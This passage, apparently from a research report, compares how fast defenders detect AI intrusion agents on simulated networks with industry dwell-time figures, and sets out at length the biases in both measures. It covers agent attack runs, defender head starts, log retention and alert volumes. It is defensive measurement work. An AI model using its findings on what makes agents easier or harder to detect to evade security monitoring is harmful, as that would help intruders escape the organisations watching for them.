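The defender's 30-minute head start and knowledge of the network made detection easier, and so did the agent's behaviour. The researchers had told the agent to be discreet, but it scanned ports and guessed passwords in large numbers, which set off many alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that its evaluation "likely overestimates" how well the defenders detect attacks. A quieter agent or a more patient human intruder might have taken longer to detect on the same networks.

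Both networks also contained traces of earlier, simulated intrusions, such as malicious software already in place. The defender had 30 minutes to find and remove them. A report on such a range should make clear that the first detection was of the agent, not of one of these traces.

The five June detection times for Opus 4.6 on the military network measure how long it took to notice an attempted break-in, since the agent never gained a foothold there. A good defence can also make detection seem less important than it is. In the April run where alias2-mini failed to notice the attack, it was watching the internal network while the agent was attacking the outward-facing systems. The agent still compromised nothing, because strong passwords and other protections were in place before the defender arrived.

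*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes further defended tests on MHBench, an open-source range, but these have no detection times. The researchers recorded how many hidden "flags" the agent captured in an hour and when it captured the first. Defenders with control of every machine kept the agent from capturing any flags. On the larger network, of 30 machines, they did this by making every server unreachable, which a working company could hardly accept. A perfect defensive score therefore doesn't imply that the defender detected anything, because it may have closed the network in advance.

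A defender can also change how long an attack takes. On the company network, the agent needed 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender, 4 hours 45 minutes against alias2-mini, and 12 hours 9 minutes against Opus 4.6. These are again single runs, but they suggest that attack times on an undefended range, or on Zero Energy, may differ from those on a network with an active defender.

### Human defenders and the shortage of detection times

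None of these tests measured how long human analysts took to notice an AI intrusion agent. Researchers could measure this on real networks, where they have already tested agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mentions ARTEMIS, a group of cooperating agents that searched a university network of 8,000 machines for weaknesses and outperformed nine of ten human participants. This result compares attackers and doesn't include a detection time.

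A stealth score may not measure time either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the OpenAI model, "evasion" is one of several categories of short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. These percentages don't measure how long either model would go unnoticed in a company network.

Among the tests described here, only the two studies from Alias Robotics and its partners report detection times, 16 in total from 24 defended runs. All 16 come from one attacking model on two networks, and the company that wrote the agents' software also developed one of the two defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, was the second-best model in AISI's test on The Last Ones and is now well behind the strongest models. None of these tests produced a detection time for the two models that solved Zero Energy.

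There is also little research on how quickly security software responds in realistic attacks. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier assessment of eleven commercial EDR products that identified this as a critical gap.

The claim that AI agents are detected within minutes in the laboratory is so far based on one model on two networks, and it excludes the runs in which the defender detected nothing.

### What a report must give

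A laboratory detection time is usable only if the report that contains it gives these facts:

- **The defence.** The report should name the security software and say whether a person or an AI agent was reading its alerts. If nobody was, the figure is a time to an automatic alert at best.
- **The defender's advantages**, including any warning of the attack, head start, passwords or plans of the network.
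- **The agent and its starting point.** An agent outside the network has more to do, and more chances to be noticed, than one that starts with a working account.
- **The events that start and stop the clock**, with the same definition for every run. "Detection" alone is too vague.
- **All the runs.** The undetected ones should appear next to the times, along with any that the researchers excluded and the reasons. The length of the runs matters too, as no test can record a detection after it has ended.
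- **The spread of the times**, or preferably the time of each run, so that a reader can see whether a headline figure is the median or the minimum.
- **Changes between runs.** The researchers should say whether they reset the network and the security software, and whether the software updated itself.
- **The source of the timestamps.** Some products group events by the hour, which makes a precision of minutes impossible.

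Balassone and colleagues provide most of this information, so readers can recalculate their results. One result, with the necessary facts, would read: "In five six-hour sessions on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an AI defender with a 30-minute head start noticed the attacking agent four times, between 21 minutes and two hours after the attacker's first action, and missed it once. The median detection time was 49 minutes."

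## Matching the start and the end of the two clocks

Suppose an intruder buys an employee's username and password from another criminal and first uses them at 03:00 on Monday the 1st. The login works and the firewall logs it, but nothing else happens for almost a week. At 22:00 on Sunday the 7th the intruder returns and begins hands-on activity, which means giving commands inside the network, for example to explore it or move between machines. The EDR software raises its first alert at 22:40. The organisation declares an incident at 15:00 on Monday the 8th, so the dwell time is 7.5 days.

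Suppose a laboratory copies the network and the EDR software, gives an AI intrusion agent the same credentials, and has it do what the intruder did on Sunday evening. The first alert comes after 40 minutes. The dwell time of 7.5 days (10,800 minutes) is 270 times the laboratory detection time, even though the intrusion and the detector are the same.

| Event | Time in the example | Dwell time | Laboratory detection time |
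|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | Monday 1st, 03:00 | Starts | |
| First telemetry | Monday 1st, 03:00 | Running | |
| First hands-on activity | Sunday 7th, 22:00 | Running | Starts |
| First alert | Sunday 7th, 22:40 | Running | Stops |
| Analyst opens the alert | Sunday night or Monday | Running | |
| Organisation declares an incident | Monday 8th, 15:00 | Stops | |
| Organisation removes the intruder | Later | | |

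The order can vary. Here the first telemetry is the firewall's record of the login, but some intrusions leave no record until hands-on activity begins.

### Dwell time as a sum

The dwell time in the example has three parts:

- from first access to first hands-on activity: 163 hours
- from first hands-on activity to first alert: 40 minutes
- from first alert to declared incident: 16 hours 20 minutes

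The parts add up to 180 hours, or 7.5 days. The laboratory measured only 40 minutes of this, or 0.4%. The last part includes the wait until an analyst opens the alert, which depends largely on staffing.

A long dwell time is therefore weak evidence of a slow detector. In an intrusion that lasted 14 days, the first alert may have come ten minutes or ten days after the hands-on activity began. Dividing 14 days by a laboratory detection time can't even show which detector was faster.

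A reader also can't isolate the middle part by subtracting other published medians from the 14-day median, because the subtraction only works for individual intrusions. For example, suppose the intruders in three cases waited 0, 0 and 20 days before starting work, and the victims then needed 10, 1 and 0 days to discover them. The dwell times are 10, 1 and 20 days, with a median of 10 days. But the median wait is 0 days and the median time from the start of work to discovery is 1 day, which add up to only 1 day.

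The end of dwell time is slightly ambiguous because Kutscher counts an alert from an organisation's own security equipment as an internal detection. If an investigator treated the 22:40 alert as the discovery, the dwell time in the example would be 6.8 days, and the factor would fall from 270 to about 245. Most of the difference between the two clocks comes from when they start.

Both clocks stop before the intruder is removed, and removal can take a while. In a phishing case that Sophos handled, the attacker kept access because the organisation was slow to reset passwords, and sent another wave of phishing emails nearly a week later. But Kutscher describes a security team, already vigilant after one intrusion, that dealt with a second within two hours of the intruders gaining access. Those two hours include the response, so they are not a dwell time.

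### Laboratory clocks that start before the break-in

A laboratory clock can also start too early to compare with dwell time, which starts only when the intruder gets in. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and the later study of imitated hacking groups, the clock started before the agent had a foothold.

In some real attacks, the first attempt comes well before the first successful break-in. Kutscher describes a 2025 campaign against Oracle E-Business Suite, software that companies use to run their finances and operations. Mandiant found attempted break-ins from July and successful ones from August. If a company resisted the July attempts but was breached in August, its dwell time would start in August, whereas a laboratory that timed from the attacker's first action would start the clock in July.

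A laboratory can correct for the different starting points because it has a log of everything the agent did. If the agent gained its foothold after 50 minutes and the defender noticed it after 70, the time to compare with dwell time is 20 minutes. If the defender noticed it after 30 minutes, before it had a foothold, the detection was a success but has no equivalent in dwell time.

Other tests avoid the problem by starting the agent inside the network. In The Last Ones, the undefended range run by AISI, the agent can start work immediately, so first access and first hands-on activity are the same event. The gap between them, which was 163 hours in the example, is zero by design.

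### Access that changes hands

In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, one group gained access and at least one other carried out the rest of the attack. Kutscher separates three events in these cases: the first activity by any attacker, the first activity by the second group (the hand-off), and the first interactive activity, which the example calls hands-on.

The median hand-off time fell from over 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds now, but it covers only the period from the initial intrusion to the hand-off. Mandiant regularly saw a further delay before the second group began to work in the network. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after a computer was infected, and the second group began work 45 minutes after that. A test that imitated only the second group's work in this case would start its clock 115 minutes after the infection.

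The hand-off usually takes longer when the first group has to find a buyer. The group advertises the access on criminal forums, and investigators can expect a period of inactivity until someone buys it.

When two groups are involved, the firm also has to decide whose arrival starts the dwell time. Kutscher says that the dataset on malicious software in ransomware cases "does not include initial access operations prior to the hand-off". If the same is true of the dwell times, the 9-day median for ransomware is measured from the second group's arrival. This makes no practical difference when the hand-off takes 22 seconds, but it could leave weeks out of the dwell time if the first group was slow to sell the access.

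Dwell time starts when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, not when the password is stolen. Sophos points out that criminals may steal credentials long before anyone uses them, and Kutscher notes that in these cases the first evidence is typically the intruder's login. Leaving out the earlier period is reasonable, since no intruder was in the network yet.

### How missing logs shorten dwell time

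Investigators can only date the first access if some record of it survives. In the example, the only record is in the firewall's log. Suppose the firewall keeps log entries for seven days. When the organisation declares the incident at 15:00 on Monday the 8th, the log starts at 15:00 on Monday the 1st, so it no longer includes the login at 03:00 that day. The earliest remaining trace is the activity at 22:00 on Sunday. The investigators would calculate a dwell time of 17 hours instead of 180, and the factor between the two clocks would drop from 270 to about 26.

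Missing logs were the second most common of the miscellaneous problems in Sophos's cases, and the number of cases where short retention was the cause doubled in a year. Sophos attributes the rise largely to firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. The retention period is counted back from the day somebody saves the logs, so if an incident response firm first copies a seven-day log four days after discovery, the log covers only the last three days before discovery.

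Some intrusions can last longer than even long log retention periods. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes espionage against American legal, software and technology firms, among others. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, a program that gave them continuing access, on network equipment that can't run EDR. They went undetected for 393 days on average, which in many cases was longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of the first break-in was gone. Kutscher reports that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that even the 360 days some choose would be too short for the average BRICKSTORM case. EDR products often keep alerts for 180 days or more, but they usually keep detailed telemetry for only 7 to 30 days.

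Some evidence can last longer than 90 days of logs, which makes it possible to establish an average of 393 days. Yoder and colleagues mention old backups, in which investigators found BRICKSTORM after the intruders had removed it from the live systems, and a Windows record of connections that often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. Such evidence gives the latest possible date for the break-in. The intruder may have arrived earlier, so the average is more likely to be too low than too high.

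#### What this does to the median

Lost logs make dwell times look shorter, which makes the gap between industry and laboratory times look smaller, but they affect some statistics more than others. The table shows five invented intrusions, assuming that each intruder left traces every day and that the investigators had only the logs as evidence.

| Logs available | Dwell times found (days) | Median | Mean |
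|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2, 9, 20, 60, 393 | 20 | 97 |
| Last 90 days | 2, 9, 20, 60, 90 | 20 | 36 |
| Last 7 days | 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 6 |

With 90 days of logs, the longest intrusion appears to last 90 days instead of 393, but it is still the longest, so the median doesn't change. BRICKSTORM therefore gives little reason to doubt Mandiant's 14-day median. It gives more reason to doubt the share of intrusions that lasted over six months, since some of these may have been counted in a shorter group. Seven-day firewall logs are a bigger problem for the median, because they can make a 20-day intrusion look like a 7-day one, which moves it from above the median to below it. Logs that last 24 hours could affect Sophos's 3-day median in the same way. The published reports don't give enough information to estimate how often this happens.

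Attackers can destroy the evidence too. In one ransomware case that Kutscher describes, the attack encrypted the network logs along with the servers. Mandiant also reports that some intruders clear logs, which can make it nearly impossible to determine when they stole data.

An investigator can also date an intrusion too early, for example by attributing an older, unrelated intruder's traces to the current one. Kutscher mentions a company that a second criminal group entered while Mandiant was still dealing with the first. But both firms write much more about missing records, so dating errors probably mostly make dwell times too short.

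#### How firms treat unknown dates

When the details of a case were unclear, Sophos asked the investigator who had led it, and excluded the case if this didn't help. Excluding these cases is sensible, but it may lower the median further. Long intrusions are more likely to last longer than the period the logs cover, so the cases with unclear dates are probably longer than average.

Sophos also charts the hours at which attacks began. It had a definite start time for only 321 cases over nearly three years, although it kept 661 cases for the latest year alone. Dwell time requires only a date, so more cases should qualify for it, but Sophos doesn't say how many cases it used to calculate its 3-day median.

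Kutscher defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection, which doesn't account for cases where the arrival date is unknown. Elsewhere in the report, dwell time starts at the "first evidence of malicious activity". The second description is more accurate because investigators can date only the evidence.

### What a laboratory run is too short to show

A laboratory run ends when the agent reaches its objective or uses up its budget, and no detection time can be longer than the run. The median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which is too short to show a 14-day dwell time even if AISI had put a SOC on that range.

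This limit can make any defender look fast. If a laboratory replayed Mandiant's entire 2025 caseload on a range but stopped each run after six hours, every detection time it recorded would be under six hours. At least 58% of the runs would have no detection time, because that share of the intrusions took more than a week to discover. The recorded times alone would suggest a very quick defender, even though the median dwell time for the same intrusions was 14 days.

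The laboratory should therefore record an undetected six-hour run as "more than six hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. If the defender noticed the agent in more than half of the runs, the median is still exact. Otherwise, the laboratory can only report that the median is longer than the run. A token budget can produce runs of different lengths, which need more care. AISI, for example, allows up to 50 million tokens in some of its shorter hacking exercises, and the time this takes depends on how fast the model works.

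Real intruders may also stay after they have got what they came for. In the Oracle campaign, they broke in and stole documents in August 2025 but didn't send the extortion emails until September. A laboratory would probably have ended the run at the theft. For spies, continued access may be the objective. Some intruders wait before they act, like the criminals in Mandiant's Asia-Pacific cases who studied their victims for months before diverting a payment. A test limited to a few hours includes none of this time.

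#### Attack duration is a different quantity

Comparing the 15.4 hours from Zero Energy with 14 days is a separate error, because 15.4 hours is how long the attack took. Better logs or longer runs wouldn't fix this. A defender may notice such an agent after 20 minutes but be unable to stop it, or may not notice it for a year.

In one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the Opus 4.6 defender on the company network detected the agent after about two hours, and the agent completed its attack after 12 hours 9 minutes. Using the longer time as the detection time would make the defender look about six times slower than it was.

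Attack duration and dwell time come close together when the attack announces itself, as with a ransom note.

### Whole days

Firms appear to count each intrusion in whole days. Mandiant's medians for internal discovery were 57.5 days in 2017 and 50.5 days in 2018, which is consistent with whole-day counts because the median of an even number of cases is the average of the middle two. Sophos reports its latest medians as 2.00, 5.00 and 6.00 days, which also suggests whole-day counts.

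Kutscher's definition includes no rounding rule. The 7.5 days in the example could become 7 if the firm subtracts one date from the other, giving a factor of 252, or 8 if it rounds up, giving a factor of 288. Rounding matters much more for short intrusions. If a firm subtracts dates, a 40-minute intrusion from 23:50 to 00:30 counts as one day, while a 20-hour intrusion from 02:00 to 22:00 on a single date counts as zero days.

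Converting a 14-day median to 336 hours or 20,160 minutes adds precision that the original figure doesn't have. If the true value is anywhere between 13.5 and 14.5 days, the converted figure could be off by up to 12 hours, which is longer than any detection time in the defended runs, all of which were about two hours or less.

### Bringing the two intervals together

The start is easier to match by changing the industry figure. IR firms could publish the time from first hands-on activity to discovery. Mandiant already dates the first interactive activity in its hand-off cases, so this is possible for at least some intrusions. Logs are also more likely to cover this later start. Researchers could instead make their agent wait six days between its first login and its first command, but this would be less informative, because unless the defender noticed the login, it would only add the chosen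 six days to the result.

The end is easier to match in the laboratory, by keeping the clock running until the defender recognises an intrusion and declares an incident. With both changes, the two figures in the example would cover the same events. The industry figure would be 17 hours, and the laboratory would have to run its SOC overnight to produce a comparable figure.

Until firms publish figures for the time from first hands-on activity to discovery, dwell time gives an upper limit. That time can't be longer than the dwell time in any intrusion, so its median in Mandiant's 2025 cases was at most 14 days, provided the surviving evidence reached back to the first hands-on activity. It may have been much shorter.

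## Correcting for which intrusions are counted

Laboratory detection times and industry dwell times may cover different intrusions even when both are measured between the same two events. Mandiant's or Sophos's median includes an intrusion only if somebody discovered it, the victim hired that firm, and the investigators could reconstruct what happened.

Insurers' databases have a similar problem. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), citing earlier work by Romanosky, explains that an incident enters a database only after it is detected, reported and recorded. It adds that recorded US data breaches grew substantially after states passed notification laws, which doesn't necessarily mean that breaches became more common. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) calls the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones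 the "reporting propensity". No firm publishes the equivalent ratio for the intrusions behind its dwell times.

### Intrusions that nobody discovers and intrusions stopped at once

Comparing sources can show how many known intrusions a single source misses, although nobody can count the undiscovered ones. British operators of essential services must report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to collect these reports for 2024 and found 30 about cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024.

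The two counts cover slightly different months, and the Centre also deals with organisations outside the reporting rules. But five of the 30 reports concerned one breach at a supplier, so the 30 represent at most 26 separate incidents. All 89 had already been discovered, so the gap excludes intrusions that remained hidden.

Some victims may never find out about an intrusion. Sophos gives the example of an attacker who logs in with valid credentials and copies data out through channels the organisation normally uses. The victim might not notice until the attacker makes contact, if the attacker ever does. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on Australian small businesses, adds that owners may be unaware of a breach for months or years, whereas ransomware makes a computer unusable and is hard to miss.

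Industry dwell times also leave out the intrusions that defenders stop fastest. Sophos's 2026 report mentions one verified use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video sent over social media. The victim promptly told the SOC, so there was no incident response investigation. An intrusion can also go uninvestigated when EDR software removes the intruder from the first machine within minutes.

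These two gaps bias the median in opposite directions. Suppose 30 of 100 intrusions are never discovered, and a firm investigates the other 70 and publishes their median dwell time. If the undiscovered intrusions are counted as the longest, the median of all 100 falls just after the 50th shortest, at about the 71st percentile of the 70, so the published median is too short.

Adding 60 intrusions that security software blocked within minutes brings the total to 160, so the median comes just after the 80th shortest. The blocked intrusions take the first 60 places, which makes the 80th intrusion the 20th of the firm's 70 cases. That is at about the 29th percentile of the firm's cases, so the published median is now too long.

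More generally, if a firm counts D intrusions, U are never discovered and B are blocked at once, the median of them all lies at this fraction of the way through the firm's cases:

1/2 + (U − B) / 2D

The table applies the formula to the example, then looks up the result in the distribution of Mandiant's 2025 dwell times.

| Never discovered | Blocked at once | Percentile of the 70 counted | Dwell time at that percentile in Mandiant's cases |
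|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 14 days |
| 30 | 0 | 71st | Between one and six months |
| 30 | 30 | 50th | 14 days |
| 30 | 60 | 29th | A week or less |

A small number of missing cases would change the median a lot. For every 100 intrusions Mandiant counted, the median would fall to a week if the missing cases included 17 more blocked intrusions than undiscovered ones, and rise to a month if undiscovered intrusions outnumbered blocked ones by about 24.

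An estimate of how often an organisation's defences work as a whole should include the blocked intrusions, but an estimate of how long an intruder lasts after getting past the automatic defences should exclude them. Both should include undiscovered intrusions, though ranking these as the longest is a convention, because some of the intruders may have stolen data and left within a day.

### Victims who hire nobody, or another firm

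An organisation with a capable security team may handle a small intrusion itself, so the case never reaches an incident response (IR) firm. Such cases are probably short, so leaving them out makes the published median dwell time too long. But according to Sophos, many organisations, especially small ones, can't recover from ransomware alone. Ransomware made up between 68% and 81% of Sophos's IR cases in each of the four years before 2024. Ransomware cases tend to be shorter than espionage cases, so their large share lowers an IR firm's median.

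Victims don't always choose the incident response firm. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* found that insurers control which firms are hired, and that a minority of firms get most of the work. A new contract with an insurer could therefore change a firm's median dwell time even if intrusions in general stayed the same.

Data from a vendor's own software has a different bias, because it covers only those willing and able to pay for the software. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* makes this point about the security company Symantec, whose software recorded incidents automatically instead of relying on owners to report them. Sophos's MDR cases have the same bias, so they are likely to make detection look faster than it is in organisations that nobody monitors.

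The mix of attacks can depend heavily on where the cases come from. Ali and Hicks also examined security advisories published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its allies in 2024. Of 14 real attacks or campaigns in them, five were espionage and five were ransomware. In the mandatory reports about healthcare in England, all five cyberattacks were ransomware. Mandiant's 2025 median dwell times were 122 days for espionage and 9 days for ransomware, so dwell times from the advisories and the healthcare reports would probably differ greatly, even if every victim had equally good monitoring.

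### Cases that the firm leaves out

Sophos excludes cases that it can't clarify, as well as those whose inclusion might expose a client or harm its relationship with that client. It also checks whether any single customer's data distorts the totals, and excludes that customer when in doubt. It doesn't say how many cases it started with.

The effect of the confidentiality rule is hard to judge. A very long intrusion at a well-known company may be easy to recognise, in which case the rule would remove long cases more often than short ones. But a famous ransomware attack is also recognisable, and ransomware intrusions tend to be short.

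Missing evidence tends to remove long cases, and it also affects Sophos's two services unequally. In 2024, logs were missing in 66% of IR cases and 39% of MDR cases. If cases with missing logs are harder to clarify, a larger share of IR cases will be excluded. Because IR dwell times are longer, the combined median will then be too short.

One of Sophos's older reports, *The song remains the same* (2023), gives enough detail to estimate part of this effect. Sophos selected 232 cases for it and could not establish a dwell time in six. The median of the other 226 was about 9 days. Even if the six had the longest dwell times, the median of all 232 would be at the 51st percentile of the 226, so leaving them out made almost no difference. It is not known how many cases Sophos rejected before it arrived at 232.

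Lawyers can also limit what anyone learns from a case. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers who direct an incident response often advise investigators not to write formal reports, and restrict access to any documents. This probably affects outside researchers more than the investigating firm's own statistics, because its investigators still know what they found.

### When the attacker announces the intrusion

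A ransom note ends the dwell time however good the victim's monitoring is. Attackers' announcements ended 14% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and the published shares and medians limit what the overall median of 14 days could become without them. The median of the remaining 86% must be at least 14 days, because at least half of the removed cases lasted 7 days or less. It can't be more than about a month, because about 62% of all the intrusions ended within 30 days. Even if that 62% included every removed case, the
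remaining 48% would still be more than half of the 86%. So removing the attackers' announcements could leave the median almost unchanged or roughly double it.

More ransomware can lower the median dwell time without any improvement in detection. Mandiant's median fell from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023, and Mandiant said the likely reason was that ransomware grew from 18% of its cases to 23%. The security specialist Anton Chuvakin comments in Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) that detection "improved" because "the attacker helped a bit more".

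But five percentage points of extra ransomware probably can't explain the whole fall. Half of the 2022 intrusions lasted 16 days or less. Suppose every ransomware case was in that half, which gives ransomware the largest possible effect. Then 39% of the non-ransomware intrusions were also that short. The extra ransomware replaces five points of other intrusions, of which about two would have been short anyway, so the share that ended within 16 days rises by three points, to 53%.

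In Mandiant's 2025 distribution, 20% of intrusions lasted between 8 and 30 days, or a little under 1% for each day. If the earlier distribution was similar, a shift of three percentage points would move the median by three or four days. The extra ransomware would then lower the median to 12 or 13 days, which would account for a little over half of the fall.

The median for ransomware cases also fell, from 9 days to 5 in 2023. This lowered the overall median less than the size of that drop suggests, because a case that shortens from 9 days to 5 was already below the overall median. Faster detection may explain some of the remaining fall. Kutscher (2024), in *M-Trends 2024*, called the fall "a big win for defenders" while acknowledging the effect of ransomware.

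The median for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves fell from 13 days to 9 in the same year. More ransomware can shorten this median too, without any improvement in detection, even though it leaves out intrusions revealed by ransom notes. If a ransom note arrives on day 5, the organisation can no longer discover that intrusion itself on day 20, so the internal group loses a slow discovery.

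Ransom notes create a further mismatch between laboratory and industry figures. The run in which an agent took over the domain in 84 minutes counts as undetected in the laboratory. If a criminal had done the same to a company and then sent a ransom demand, an IR firm would have recorded a dwell time of a few hours, among the shortest in its caseload. To correct for this, a reader can exclude intrusions announced by the attacker from the industry figure or rank them as undetected by the victim.

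### How adding MDR cases halved Sophos's median

A firm's median dwell time can change when it adds a new group of cases, even if dwell times for each kind of intrusion stay the same. Sophos (2025) confirmed that this was the main reason its median fell from 4 days to 2 in 2024. It described dwell times in IR cases as stable, at 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for other attacks. Brenner reports in *MDR vs IR* that the median was 7 days for all IR cases and 1 day for all MDR cases.

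A small invented caseload reproduces these figures. Suppose five IR cases lasted 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30 days, for a median of 7, and eleven MDR cases lasted 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9 days, for a median of 1. Combining all 16 cases lowers the median from the IR cases' 7 days to 2, even though the five IR victims noticed their intruders no sooner.

The median may even have risen for comparable cases. If the earlier 4 days came from IR cases alone, it should be compared with the 7 days for IR in 2024. A rise from 4 to 7 days is hard to reconcile with Sophos's description of IR dwell times as stable, so the 4 days may have covered a different mix of cases.

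The difference between 7 days and 1 day is also not entirely due to MDR, because ransomware is much more common in the IR cases. For ransomware, the median was 4 days in IR cases and 3 days in MDR cases. For all other attacks, it was 11.5 days in IR cases and 1 day in MDR cases. Brenner compares 7 days with 3 for ransomware, apparently by using the median for all IR cases.

Separating ransomware from other attacks is also imperfect, because the speed of detection affects how a case is classified. If an MDR team stops an extortionist before the files are encrypted, Sophos may classify the case as a network breach. The ransomware group is then left with the attacks that the team didn't stop in time. In many of these, a machine without security software encrypts files elsewhere on the network. The ransomware comparison (4 days with 3) may therefore understate the benefit of MDR, while the comparison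 for other attacks (11.5 days with 1) may overstate it.

### Intrusions still under way

Published dwell times don't include an intruder who broke in during June 2025 and is still hidden. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) describes the resulting bias, in which a recent incident can appear in a database only if it was reported soon after it happened.

The size of the bias depends on whether a firm groups its cases by the year they began or the year they were discovered. Suppose half of all intrusions last a week and half last a year, and the number of new intrusions doubles from 100 in 2024 to 200 in 2025. At the end of 2025, a list of intrusions that began that year contains about 100 short ones and no long ones. A list of intrusions discovered that year also contains the 50 long ones from 2024, so a third of its cases are long, compared with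 half of all intrusions.

Mandiant groups its cases by the year of the investigation, which resembles the second list. If the number and length of intrusions stayed constant, long intrusions from earlier years would make up for those still hidden, and the bias would disappear. When intrusions are increasing, short ones are overrepresented. The bias is greatest for a new kind of attack. If it first appeared six months ago, no known case can have lasted longer than that. This also applies to intrusions by AI agents.

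Sangari and Dallal estimate what share of incidents becomes known within a given time, then divide the reported count by that share. For example, if 40% of incidents become known within a year, 200 known incidents from a year ago imply about 500 in total. In their data, this correction turned an apparent recent decline in incidents into an increase. They measured the delay until an incident was reported, not just discovered, so their estimates don't apply directly to dwell time.

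The correction is also imprecise. Some of Sangari and Dallal's predictions were too low and others too high when compared with counts from a year later, partly because the delays changed over time. The correction also can't account for incidents that never become known. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), which estimates breaches that have occurred but not yet been reported, excludes any with a delay longer than a year. In Mandiant's data, 6% of intrusions lasted that long.

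### What a laboratory selects

Laboratory researchers know about every run, including those in which the defender noticed nothing. But they also choose the scenarios, target networks and models, and there is no reason to expect those choices to match the intrusions that an IR firm sees. Ali and Hicks similarly argue that test results for automated defence depend on how well the simulated attacks match the behaviour of real attackers.

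The defended runs with imitated hacking groups show how much the choice of network can matter. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the median detection time was 49 minutes in five runs on the company network and 23 minutes in five runs on the military one, counting an undetected run as the slowest. The median of all ten runs is about 33 minutes, but that figure depends on the researchers' decision to give the networks equal numbers of runs.

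A reader can change this balance by weighting the runs. If 80% of the relevant real victims resemble the company network, its five runs should carry 80% of the weight, or 16% each, and the military runs 4% each. The weighted median is the time at which the weights, added from the fastest run to the slowest, reach 50%. It is 49 minutes with these weights, and 23 minutes if 80% of victims resemble the military network instead. Averaging the two networks' medians would give the wrong answer in both cases.

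The laboratory results can also be filtered the way industry figures are, because the outcome of every run is known. Dwell time requires a successful break-in, so the filter excludes the five military runs, in which the agent never gained a foothold. It also excludes the undetected run on the company network, if nobody would have discovered it later. The four remaining times, 21, 30, 49 and 121 minutes, have a median of about 40 minutes. This median is the better figure to compare with a published dwell time, which also leaves out undetected intrusions. The median for all five company runs, 49 minutes, is a better measure of the defender's performance because it includes the undetected run.

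Neither method can account for a kind of intrusion that the laboratory never ran. For example, fraudulent North Korean employees helped raise Mandiant's 2025 median dwell time, but these ten runs included no intrusions of that kind, so no weighting of them can represent it.

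## Allowing for staffing, alert queues and gaps in monitoring

In the example of the stolen password, the EDR software raised its first alert at 22:40 on Sunday, and the organisation declared an incident at 15:00 on Monday. If its analysts work from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, nobody was there to read the alert for the first 9 hours and 20 minutes. The analysts then took another 7 hours to reach the alert, confirm it and investigate it. A laboratory that stops timing at the first alert leaves out all of this time.

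An alert may not lead to a discovery. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A recently installed tool detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms.

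### How many alerts are real

When intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, a result that *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits to earlier work by Axelsson. If one record in a million comes from an intruder, and a detector flags 99% of hostile records and 0.1% of harmless ones, every million records will produce about 1,000 false alerts and one true one.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, has the best measurements from a real SOC. It analyses 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and a SOC of nine people. Later in that period, the SOC received about 25,000 alerts a day, and a program handled all but about 13,800 of them. If all nine people had worked eight hours every day on nothing else, each remaining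 alert would have received about 19 seconds of one person's time.

Only 0.01% of the alerts in that later part came from successful attacks, and 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by the organisation's own staff. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that nobody noticed.

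Even 0.01% gives too favourable an impression, because a single noisy attack caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts it represents. The other two known attacks in the period together produced 13 alerts, or about one in every million.

The share of alerts that are false depends on the organisation and on what its analysts count as false. People often put it at 99%. The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* comes from one of the 21 SOC staff whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. The researchers concluded that it mostly referred to benign triggers. Another interviewee described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. In a separate survey, one analyst reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported that 50 in 200 were.

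*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two accounts of the workload at a large internet company's SOC. The abstract mentions tens of thousands of raw alerts a day, with thousands left for manual triage. A later passage mentions thousands of raw alerts, with hundreds of high-priority ones left for manual investigation. The second account better fits the paper's trial of an AI investigator. The AI processed 53,849 alerts while staff checked ten of its results a day, 980 in total, which implies about 98 days and 550 alerts a day. Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-priority alert, so a day's 550 alerts would take them 92 to 183 hours.

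Most organisations get far fewer alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 a day in a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, conducted for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. A few very large organisations raised the mean to close to 1,000.

### From the first alert to recognition

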